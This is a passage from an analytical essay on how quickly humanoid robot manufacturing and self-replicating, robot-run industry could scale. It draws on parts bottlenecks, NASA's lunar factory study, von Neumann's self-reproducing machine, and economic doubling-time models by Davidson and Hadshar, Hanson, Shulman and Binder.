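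Other parts besides reducers would also be a problem at those volumes. Current output of torque sensors would support only about 1.25 million humanoids a year, as would that of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position. Makers would have to increase output of both eightfold to reach 10 million. Denain and Rivière warn that public data on these parts are incomplete and probably understate output. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that suppliers of many critical parts are at an early stage of preparing for mass production. Actuators, the units of motor and gearing that move the joints, account for 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

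Any missing part can delay a robot's completion. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and its output will depend on the slowest supplier, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

### Humanoid output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière consider factories and parts together to estimate how many humanoids the world could make per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They expect manufacturers to spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of production at full speed.

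- **1.5 to 3 million a year** seems clearly achievable.
- **5 to 10 million a year** is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time.
- **More than 15 million a year** would require unusually good luck, and probably simple hands.

These are production rates, and fewer robots would already be at work. If output grew steadily from 200,000 to 10 million a year, factories would have made about 7.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. Running day and night at human speed, they could do as much work as about 30 million full-time workers, compared with the billions of people who do physical work today.

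More complex hands would lower the estimates. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a fairly cheap robot with about 22 reducers and hands that aren't very dexterous. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière calculate that widespread use of such hands could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. If the number rose from 22 to 66 and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears for the fingers, today's output of 12 million strain wave gears would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids, less than half the ceiling with simple hands. Even that figure could be too high, since finger gears are much smaller than the ones most suppliers make. Musk and other Tesla executives said in October 2026 that the hands, with their custom gears, remain the hardest part of the hardware.

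How much this matters depends on how dexterous robots need to be, which is disputed. Denain and Rivière expect early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are often enough. If Brooks is right that replacing people in most jobs takes something close to a human hand, the robot that sets off the surge in demand would also be the hardest to mass-produce.

### Todd's billion robots a year

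Todd assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 when companies make about 10,000 a year, and that the cost falls by 20 per cent each time production doubles, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would increase production 1,024-fold and multiply the cost by 0.8^10, or about 0.11, bringing it to roughly $10,000, which is similar to the cost of making a car. A humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks it could eventually cost $1,000. He doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make.

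The result is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. Todd mentions estimates from other industries of 5 to 40 per cent per doubling. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $60,000 at the 5 per cent rate and about $600 at the 40 per cent rate.

Recent prices suggest that Todd's starting cost was too high, at least for small robots. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree sells the G1 for $27,300 before tax with a gross margin of 67 per cent, which implies it costs about $9,000 to make. That is already below the $10,000 he expected after a thousandfold increase in production. But a G1 is the size of a child and people buy it mostly for research, so a full-size robot with durable hands could still cost much more.

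Todd estimates that labour from a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance might double that, and electricity would add 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that expense to become negligible within six years because AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. The total would then be less than a dollar an hour, and at that price he thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

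Todd uses the weight of cars produced each year to argue that factories could meet this demand. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If converted car plants made half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

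Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A car plant's presses and paint shops can't cut precision gears. Making a billion robots a year, with 6 planetary reducers in each, would require 6 billion reducers a year, or 2,000 times current output. To reach that in five years, output would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year, roughly the rate for synthetic rubber, the fastest in the wartime table. Makers of sensors, encoders and screws would have to grow almost as fast, and the world would have to stop making cars. Todd acknowledges that a particular part could become a bottleneck, and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct him.

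He also gives a much slower estimate that assumes car plants can't be converted. If output doubled every year from 10,000, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion. His five-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on reusing the car industry, including its parts suppliers. Tesla's experience supports his view of how quickly a company can clear and refit a building, but no one will know how quickly a converted plant reaches full output until late 2027 at the earliest.

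### Why Lee expects 10 to 20 years

Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but his doubts are mostly about the years before that. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Engineers would have to make the robot cheap, durable and easy to fix before anyone wanted millions of them. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out would not be worth buying, however skilled it was.

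Lee's main example is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements. When he visited one of its sites about six years before the conversation, the robots already worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still uncommon. As far as he knows, they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back. The example shows that a robot can work well for years without becoming common, though one that could do most manual jobs would earn far more than one that delivers lunches.

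AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that making a prototype, designing it for mass production and setting up supply and maintenance networks are "entirely separate challenges". Safety rules could also slow sales. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, drones and driverless cars spread while their regulations were still immature, but a humanoid in a factory has to meet existing rules for industrial machines.

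Todd's estimate starts when robots can truly substitute for workers, and he assumes that each robot lasts three years without a break. Lee's 10 to 20 years start at the prototype, so they include engineering that Todd assumes is already done. Lee also counts robots in use, whereas Todd counts robots made each year.

Allowing for this, Lee's estimate is not far from Denain and Rivière's. They estimate that output would reach between 1.5 and 10 million robots a year three years after demand surged. If output then doubled every year and none of the robots wore out, 100 million would be in use about six to nine years after the surge. Adding a few years to turn the prototype into a durable product would bring the total time into Lee's range.

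The remaining difference is how much AI itself would help. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make it 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions, partly because the first robots could help build more factories. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of his post, expects a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. With the present kind of joints, that would require output of planetary reducers to double about every five weeks, but the fastest new factories take six months to build.

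## Has a machine or factory ever copied itself?

Machines have assembled copies of themselves from ready-made parts, but none has made a complete copy from raw materials without human help. In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a small robot out of four motorised cubes. It stacked four more cubes into a second robot in a few minutes. People had made the cubes, including their motors and chips, and put them where the robot could reach them.

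How impressive this is depends on what counts as a part. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann warned that if the parts are complicated enough, there is no problem left to solve. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would reproduce easily.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, so it seemed that machines could only produce simpler machines. A machine that copies itself also needs a full plan of itself, but if the plan is part of the machine, the plan must include a plan of itself, and so on without end.

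He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. It has four components:

- **The constructor, A,** reads a description of any machine X and builds X. It uses up the description as it goes.
- **The copier, B,** duplicates a description without acting on it.
- **The controller, C,** switches A and B on in the right order.
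- **The instructions, φ(X),** are the description of X, recorded on a chain of girders. A side piece on the chain stands for one, and a gap stands for zero.

The controller first runs the copier, which turns one description into two. It then runs the constructor, which builds X from one of them, and then attaches the other description to X and releases the pair. If the description is φ(A + B + C), X is A + B + C and the machine has copied itself. If the copier makes three descriptions instead of two, the parent keeps one and can reproduce again.

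The machine has to follow its instructions to build its offspring, and copy them so that the offspring can reproduce too. Using the instructions both ways also solves the puzzle about plans. The instructions, φ(A + B + C), describe the machine but don't have to describe themselves, because the copier can duplicate them without a description. Cells use DNA in the same two ways.

Von Neumann objected to copying the machine directly by inspecting it piece by piece, because probing a working machine can set parts of it in motion and change it, whereas a chain of instructions stays still. The instructions can also include a further product, D, so a self-copying factory could make useful goods as well as more factories.

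But this design assumes that the parts already exist, and it ignores energy. Von Neumann said that simplifying the parts had "thrown half of the problem out the window," and perhaps the more important half. Even the half he kept is hard to build. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) presents a design for a mechanical version made from five kinds of blocks, with instructions that would take up 72,960 blocks. The paper doesn't claim to demonstrate a working machine, and it lists jamming as one of the biggest problems.

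### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a factory that would copy itself from lunar soil. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a "seed" of 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. The table gives the group's estimates for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own components per working year.

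| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a solid floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plants | Extract metals and other elements | 15 to 76 |
| Fabrication machines | Cast and cut parts, make electronics | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly section | Store parts, assemble and repair machines | 6 to 7 |
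| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | Supply electricity | 22 |

These figures add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the seed would take roughly 0.6 to 1.5 working years to produce its own mass. The study group had already chosen 100 tonnes and one year as trial values, partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much mass. The estimates show that the target is not absurd, but NASA calls them crude. In another design of the period, described in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, a 37-tonne installation would copy its main units in 90 days.

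NASA's growth table also counts one working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If each seed built its own copy, there would be 512 seeds after ten working years, including a first year of setup. If all the seeds worked together on each new one, there would be 12,367. New machines would then start work before a whole factory was finished, which would cut the doubling time from one working year to about 0.69.

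### Closure and the last few per cent

*Closure* is the share of a self-copying system's needs that it can supply itself. NASA distinguishes three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can obtain all its materials and turn them into all its parts, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control every step itself. A lunar factory that made all its own machines but relied on operators on Earth to steer them would lack information closure. The system also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

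Closing the list of parts is difficult because each machine added to make a part has parts of its own. To make a gear, a factory needs a gear cutter, which contains bearings, which need a grinding machine. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, and each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that are not yet on the list. The full list then has 1,000/(1 − m) kinds, or 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. In human industry the list does end, since people and their existing machines make all the machines there are.

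NASA calculated that a lunar factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of the materials it needs by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, but the rest can require far more. Obtaining all 84 elements that American industry uses, in the same proportions, would take 2,984 kilograms of soil, because some are very rare on the Moon. NASA's own design uses only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms. Engineers can therefore make it much easier for a factory to supply all its own materials by avoiding rare ones, although the replacements may work less well.

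NASA suggests that it may be cheaper for a factory to make 90 to 95 per cent of itself and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts." They include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Imports have to grow as fast as the system does. Suppose an automated industry weighs 100 tonnes, doubles every year and makes 95 per cent of its own mass. In the first year it needs 5 tonnes of imports. After ten doublings it weighs 102,400 tonnes and needs 5,120 tonnes of imports to double again. If its suppliers can send only 50 tonnes a year, it can add at most 50/0.05 = 1,000 tonnes a year, however fast its own machines work, and growth would stop compounding once it reached that limit. Making 99 per cent of its own mass would raise the limit to 5,000 tonnes a year, but growth would still stop compounding there.

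On Earth, a robot-run industry could buy from large existing industries, so it could expand quickly while it was still a small customer. Reducer makers, for instance, already produce enough gears for about half a million simple humanoids a year. Beyond that, the robot industry could grow only as fast as the reducer makers did, unless it learned to make its own gears. The need for human labour could limit growth in the same way. If every thousand robots need one human mechanic, a million robots need a thousand mechanics and a billion need a million.

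### A smaller seed that becomes more capable

Three decades after the NASA study, engineers at the Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with equipment that can't copy itself at all. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a first set of machines weighing 7.7 tonnes. The set includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth control the robots at first.

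The first set of equipment makes a second set that is cruder, built from poor alloys and about two and a half times as heavy. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated parts. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third generation to 95, 99 and 100 per cent in the next three. People would land between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment in total over about 20 years. Landing 12 tonnes would produce an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots, while landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster could produce one of 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots.

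Metzger and colleagues also modelled a lunar industry that makes everything except computer chips. The mass of chips it has to import grows exponentially, and within a few decades even chips become too expensive to launch. They conclude that the Moon would need its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The plan's most demanding assumption is probably that robots will eventually build these machines as easily as people do.

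The speed of the plan depends heavily on the printers' output. In the main version, each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates that the eight printers would then make 24.5 tonnes a year, enough for the heavier second set in about nine months. But commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote. At 0.10 kilograms an hour, with sunlight 40 per cent of the time and a fifth of the output not good enough to use directly, the printers would make 2.24 tonnes a year, and the second set would take more than eight years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which could be much faster.

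### What people have built so far

The NASA group proposed testing self-copying in four stages of increasing difficulty:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and loads its program into the copy, which then does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts.
4. The system starts from ores and soil.

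Lipson's cubes belong to the first stage, though their parts are unusually complicated. RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in the mid-2000s, worked on part of the third. Its 3D printers can print many of the plastic parts for another printer, which made up about half of all the parts in early models, not counting nuts and bolts. The printers can't do the assembly that the first stage requires, so people bought the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and plastic and put the new printer together by hand.

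Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, comes closer to automating assembly. It has used its own robots to help make new ones for decades, and some of its production can run for long periods without anyone present. But Fanuc's engineers design the robots and the production lines, its staff keep the lines running, and other companies supply materials and parts such as steel, chips and bearings. The robots can also do these jobs only in a factory that engineers have arranged around them, so they could not set up a second factory on their own.

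Some makers of humanoids also want their robots to work on the production line. Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at its factory in California. The same year, Apptronik and the contract manufacturer Jabil planned to have newly built Apollo robots do simple jobs, such as sorting and moving parts, in the factory that built them. These plans would replace some workers in the final factory but leave the rest of the supply chain unchanged, including the plants that make motors, gears, batteries and chips. People would also still do much of the skilled work inside the factory, since today's humanoids mostly carry and load things.

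### What has to be copied

Robots are a small part of what a self-copying industry has to make. In the NASA seed, the robots that assemble and repair machines account for 4 to 5 of the 100 tonnes, while the chemical plants and the solar roof make up more than half of the estimated mass. The three humanoids in the plan by Metzger and colleagues are about 6 per cent of the first set. Most of the other equipment digs, refines or shapes material, or supplies power.

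These machines don't all need to be in one place, either. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because industries on Earth don't reproduce as complete sets. One site can make chips for all the others, and a large refinery can serve many factories more cheaply than a small refinery in each. It is therefore much more realistic to expect a network of mines, power stations, refineries and factories to copy itself than to expect a robot, or even a single factory, to do so. Human industry is already such a network, but it includes billions of people. NASA concluded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient network of machines could be, and no one has since built one that would settle the question.

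The speed of a single robot is therefore a poor guide to how fast such an industry could grow. If each robot assembled a copy of itself every day, the number of robots would double daily at first, but they would soon run out of gears and motors and have to wait for the rest of the network to expand.

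## How fast could robot-run industry double, on simple estimates?

The simplest way to estimate how fast a whole network of mines, power stations and factories could copy itself is to treat everything in it as one quantity of capital. The doubling time then depends on how long that capital takes to produce its own value in new capital. The best-known estimates range from a few months to about two years. They all assume that industry no longer needs human workers, so they don't help predict when that will happen.

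### Growth when capital includes the workers

Suppose an industry owns capital worth K and produces output worth A × K a year. If it reinvests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, its capital grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ

Economists call this an AK model. If each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, the industry reinvests all of it and nothing wears out, then the growth rate g is 0.5 and the capital doubles in about 1.4 years. It keeps doubling at that pace as long as A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, stays the same.

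In an ordinary economy, A falls as capital accumulates because the number of workers grows slowly. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that if machines are a poor substitute for people, extra capital only pushes output towards a ceiling set by the workforce. After that, output per person can grow only if technology makes workers more productive. But if capital includes robots that can do everything workers do, the workforce grows with capital and A doesn't fall.

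Robot-run industry can keep doubling only if robots can make robots. If they can do every other job, they raise the limit on output but don't remove it, because only so many people are available to build them. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, calculate how productive robots must be to remove the limit. In one of their examples, one person's labour, with unlimited machinery, can supply the services of at most two robots. If a robot does 60 per cent as much work as a person, its labour can supply up to 1.2 robots, and people are no longer needed. At 40 per cent, it can supply at most 0.8 of a robot, so robots can't maintain their own numbers.

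In the example, robots can therefore sustain growth if they are more than half as productive as people at making robots, although the threshold depends on how well machinery can make up for a shortage of labour. Ray and Mookherjee prove that when robots pass this threshold and some households are patient enough to keep investing, income per person grows without limit, even if technology never improves. Their proof assumes that machines can already do every task at some cost. They write that "the technology is already upon us," which is hard to reconcile with how robots perform in factories today.

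### What American factories produce

Davidson and Hadshar estimate A from official data on American manufacturing. In 2022, manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought. Davidson and Hadshar write "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, but this must be a slip, because the American economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it.

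Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years, the time the factories would need to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (Davidson and Hadshar print the formula as value added divided by capital, but their examples correctly divide capital by value added.) Capital would double in that time if all the new machines stood idle until a complete second set was ready. If each machine starts work as soon as it is finished, A is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and capital doubles in 0.69/0.48 = 1.4 years. NASA's lunar factories saved time in the same way when they all worked together on each new one.

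The table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions. The 10 per cent rate of wear is only an illustration.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no wear | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| All output reinvested, 10 per cent of capital wears out each year | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| The same, but new capital takes a year to start work | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
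| Half of output reinvested, 10 per cent wear, no delay | 0.14 | 4.9 years |

How much an industry reinvests affects its doubling time more than either wear or delay does. An industry that sold half its output to consumers would take more than twice as long to double as one that reinvested all of it.

Davidson and Hadshar start from a doubling time of two years and shorten it to "roughly 1 year or less." They accept that their ratio ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But they expect robots to cost less than people, and the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost that remains. A rough calculation supports them on labour. About 13 million people work in American manufacturing, and a $100,000 robot for each of them would add $1.3 trillion to the capital. That would raise the simple ratio from 2.1 years to 2.6, or by less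 if each robot worked several shifts. The gain from running at night is less certain, because some of the most expensive plants, such as refineries and chip factories, already run at night.

Davidson and Hadshar's data support a doubling time of about two years. They reduce this to a year by assuming that superhuman AI management would shorten it by a factor of two to four. Their figures for better workers and better-run firms multiply to six, but they consider that too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. The factor of two to four is therefore a judgement about what AI could add.

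A more serious weakness is that manufacturing can't double by itself. A machine-tool factory needs steel, electricity, freight and a building, and its value added excludes what it buys from other industries. Those industries would have to double too, and some of them, such as power companies and railways, need much more capital for each dollar of value added. Factories also make a lot of food, clothing and medicine, which can't be reinvested as machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids these problems by including every industry in its calculation.

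### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single robot. They imagine that tomorrow we have humanoids that can do every physical task as well as a person and cost as much as today's robots. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and under expert AI control it might get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in 100,000/240,000 of a year, or five months. (Their text has this formula upside down too.) Their full range of prices, $30,000 to $150,000, gives payback times of six weeks to seven and a half months.

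The calculation uses the price of today's robots but assumes abilities that no robot yet has. Hands good enough for every manual job might cost far more. The $40,000 is also what manual work earns while people do it. If robots became plentiful, their work would sell for less, so each robot would take longer to earn back its price. Robots would become cheaper too, since less of their cost would go on wages, but we can't tell from today's wages and prices whether the price of robots or the price of their work would fall faster.

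### Why payback is not replication

Even if the payback time is right, the number of robots could take much longer to double, as the example of computer chips shows. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman considers a $30,000 AI chip that does skilled work worth $100 an hour. It would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion. Even if it had spent all its revenue on new plants, it would have needed about 17 months to pay for a second set. Shulman argues that buyers could pay much higher prices to finance faster expansion, which is true, but the plants would still take time to build.

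A robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to pay for a new factory out of one year's output, so the factory cost per robot is ten times higher. With a doubling time of two years, it is five times higher.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of two years is compatible with these costs. They say a robot would produce six times as much value in two years as in five months, enough to cover costs five times as high. But two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months, so the robot would fall slightly short if its $100,000 price consisted entirely of factory costs. In practice, much of the price covers other things. If factories accounted for a fifth of it and the rest stayed the same, a robot would earn its full cost in about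 13 months. The right share is probably larger than the one in the robot maker's own accounts, because the companies that make gears and motors would need new factories too.

Building quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories within weeks instead of the usual one to two years. For these reasons, they raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then roughly halve it, assuming that human thinking accounts for half the cost of making robots and that AI would do it almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the one based on manufacturing.

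The paper gives two inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Just before the longer figure, the paper argues that people would help to build the first robots and that existing factories could switch to making them, which should shorten the time. It also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, although those industries were small and could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy. The shorter figure is closer to the paper's calculations. Without the assumed gains from AI, both of its methods give roughly one to two and a half years, if industry reinvests everything it makes.

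### Hanson's 18 months

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar number more than twenty years earlier in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, machines gradually become cheap enough to replace people. The world economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before this happens, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows at a rate of 45 per cent and doubles every 18 months.

Once machines do all the work, the growth rate in Hanson's model is

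g = (a + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, 0.01 a year, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, 0.347 a year if they halve every two years. A 1 per cent increase in ordinary capital raises output by 0.5 per cent, so k is 0.5. The same increase in computers and machine workers together raises output by 0.27 per cent, so m is 0.27. The formula gives (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347)/0.23, or about 0.45 a year.

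Most of this growth comes from computers getting cheaper, not from machines copying themselves. If computer prices stopped falling, p would be zero and the growth rate would be 0.01/0.23, or about 4 per cent a year, even with machines doing all the work. Growth would be this slow because k and m add up to only 0.77, so doubling all the machines less than doubles output. Trammell and Korinek, who restate the model, attribute the shortfall to a fixed supply of land. Hanson's economy is therefore not an AK economy, and his 18-month doubling time doesn't measure the same thing as Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time, which holds the machines' technology constant.

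Hanson calls his numbers conservative, but the doubling time depends heavily on his assumptions. Raising the response to each input by a fifth cuts it to less than six months, while keeping some jobs for people lengthens it to 27 months. He also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready instantly, and he prices machine workers like computers, whose cost has fallen much faster than that of motors and gears. Hanson defends such fast growth by citing his own projection from historical trends, but that projection put the shift to a doubling time of one or two years at around 2025, and the shift has not happened.

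### Shulman's robots

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman gave an estimate much like Davidson and Hadshar's second one. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that worked all the time at the level of the best workers might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself within months.

Shulman then estimates physical growth rather than financial return. He says that capital costs might rise tenfold if industry had to pay for its factories in one year instead of ten. But he expects mass production, better designs and the end of human wages to cut the cost of a robot at least tenfold, perhaps to $5,000. The two changes roughly cancel, leaving a doubling time of less than a year, which he expects to fall to months.

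This result depends on the tenfold saving. Without it, a robot that produces $250,000 of value a year would still cost $50,000. If all of that cost were for factories, the robot would take about 17 months to produce enough value to cover its replacement and the factory capacity needed to make it. Shulman's faster figure therefore depends partly on better technology, whereas Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate the starting speed with existing machines.

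In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman adds a check that doesn't depend on wages. Researchers have measured how long solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them. The leading types take under a year, and thin-film panels in sunny deserts take about two-thirds of a year. So energy needs alone would not rule out a doubling time of about a year. But these studies have the same problem as the price of a robot, because they spread the energy used to build the panel factory over many years of production. They also cover only energy, and panels can't do the other work that doubling requires, such as mining silicon and building factories.

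### How independent the estimates are

The four estimates near one year overlap a good deal, so they only partly confirm one another. Shulman, like Davidson and Hadshar, compares a robot's price with a worker's earnings, assumes round-the-clock work at the level of the best workers, and multiplies factory costs by ten for a one-year doubling. Todd's argument that car factories could make a billion robots a year, based on the weight of the cars, also appears in Shulman's 2023 interview. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and another researcher, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting that they compare capital with output. Hanson's model is more independent, but it gives a similar number for a different reason.

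All the estimates also assume that machines can do nearly every job, including mining, construction and repairs, and that their owners keep reinvesting on a huge scale. If either assumption is wrong, growth would be slower than estimated. Only Hanson calculates what would happen if people kept some of the work, and his 27-month estimate assumes that more machines can always partly make up for too few people. Growth would be slower still if a shortage of people in the remaining human jobs held back the whole economy.

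## What do national production accounts imply about the fastest growth?

Governments publish accounts that include the suppliers missing from an estimate based on factories alone. An *input-output table* shows how much each industry buys from every other industry in a year. For example, it includes the ore, electricity and machining that aluminium smelters buy, and the aluminium that aircraft manufacturers buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

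The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could return to war production. The steel forecast is good evidence that the tables capture real physical links between industries. But it covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, and an economy that doubled every year would put far more strain on those links.

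Binder derives a maximum growth rate from the tables using a calculation by von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine. Von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and never changed its production methods. Economists call this rate the *von Neumann growth rate*. It measures growth in physical output, not gross domestic product, because goods that machines made in ever larger quantities would become so cheap that their total price would poorly reflect their quantity.

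### The balance that sets the growth rate

Imagine an economy with no consumers and no foreign trade. Its products then have only three uses. Industries use them up as materials, replace worn-out capital with them, or add them to their capital. For all industries together, this gives

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what every industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate. A, D and B are matrices, which are grids of numbers with a row for each product and a column for each industry. (This A is different from the A in the AK model, which was output per dollar of capital.)

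- A contains the materials. Its entry for steel and cars is the value of the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars.
- B contains the capital. Its entry for machine tools and cars is the value of the machine tools that a car maker must own to produce a dollar's worth of cars a year.
- D contains replacements. Its entry for machine tools and cars is the value of the machine tools that the car maker must replace each year for each dollar of output.

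The growth rate multiplies B because an industry that grows by 10 per cent a year needs 10 per cent more of every machine and building it owns.

The von Neumann rate is the highest g at which some mix of products can supply all the new capital the economy needs. At a lower g, the economy has goods left over that it could have invested. Only one mix of industries works at the von Neumann rate, because any other makes too much of some products and too little of others, and the shortages slow the whole economy's growth.

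The balance can be rewritten as (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x, where I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged. Multiplying the right mix, x, by the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B therefore rescales it without changing its proportions. Such a mix is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor, 1/g, is called an eigenvalue. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that when industries all depend on one another, directly or through suppliers, exactly one such mix has a positive output for every industry. A computer can find it quickly even for hundreds of industries.

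### An economy with two industries

With only two industries, we can do the calculation by hand. Making a dollar of machinery uses up 20 cents of machinery, such as tools and spare parts, and 10 cents of energy. Making a dollar of energy uses up 10 cents of machinery and 10 cents of energy. To produce a dollar's worth a year, the machinery industry must own 80 cents' worth of machinery, and the energy industry must own $2.50 worth. A tenth of this machinery wears out every year.

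Nobody can build a factory out of energy, so the economy should produce only as much energy as it uses. If M is machinery output and E is energy output, then E = 0.1M + 0.1E, so M must be nine times E.

Suppose the economy makes $9 of machinery and $1 of energy. It uses up 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = $1.90 of the machinery, which leaves $7.10 to invest. Its capital is worth 0.8 × 9 + 2.5 × 1 = $9.70. The investment has to replace a tenth of this capital and increase it at the rate g, so

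7.10 = (0.1 + g) × 9.70

The growth rate is about 0.63 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

The economy would grow more slowly with a different mix. If it made $8 of machinery and $2 of energy, it would waste half the energy. It would have only $6.20 of machinery with which to maintain and expand $11.40 of capital, so it would grow at 0.44 a year if it kept that mix. With less than $1 of energy for every $9 of machinery, some machines would stand idle for lack of power.

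Now suppose the energy industry needs $5 of machinery per dollar of output, twice as much as before. Total capital rises to $12.20, and growth falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 1.4 years. Energy is only a tenth of the economy's output, but it already held a quarter of the capital before the change. An industry's share of output can therefore be a poor guide to how much it slows growth.

### Growth rates for American industry

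*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same balance for the United States. Binder's calculation uses 398 of the roughly 400 industries in the official tables for 2017, the latest detailed set. He adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that private industry depends on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

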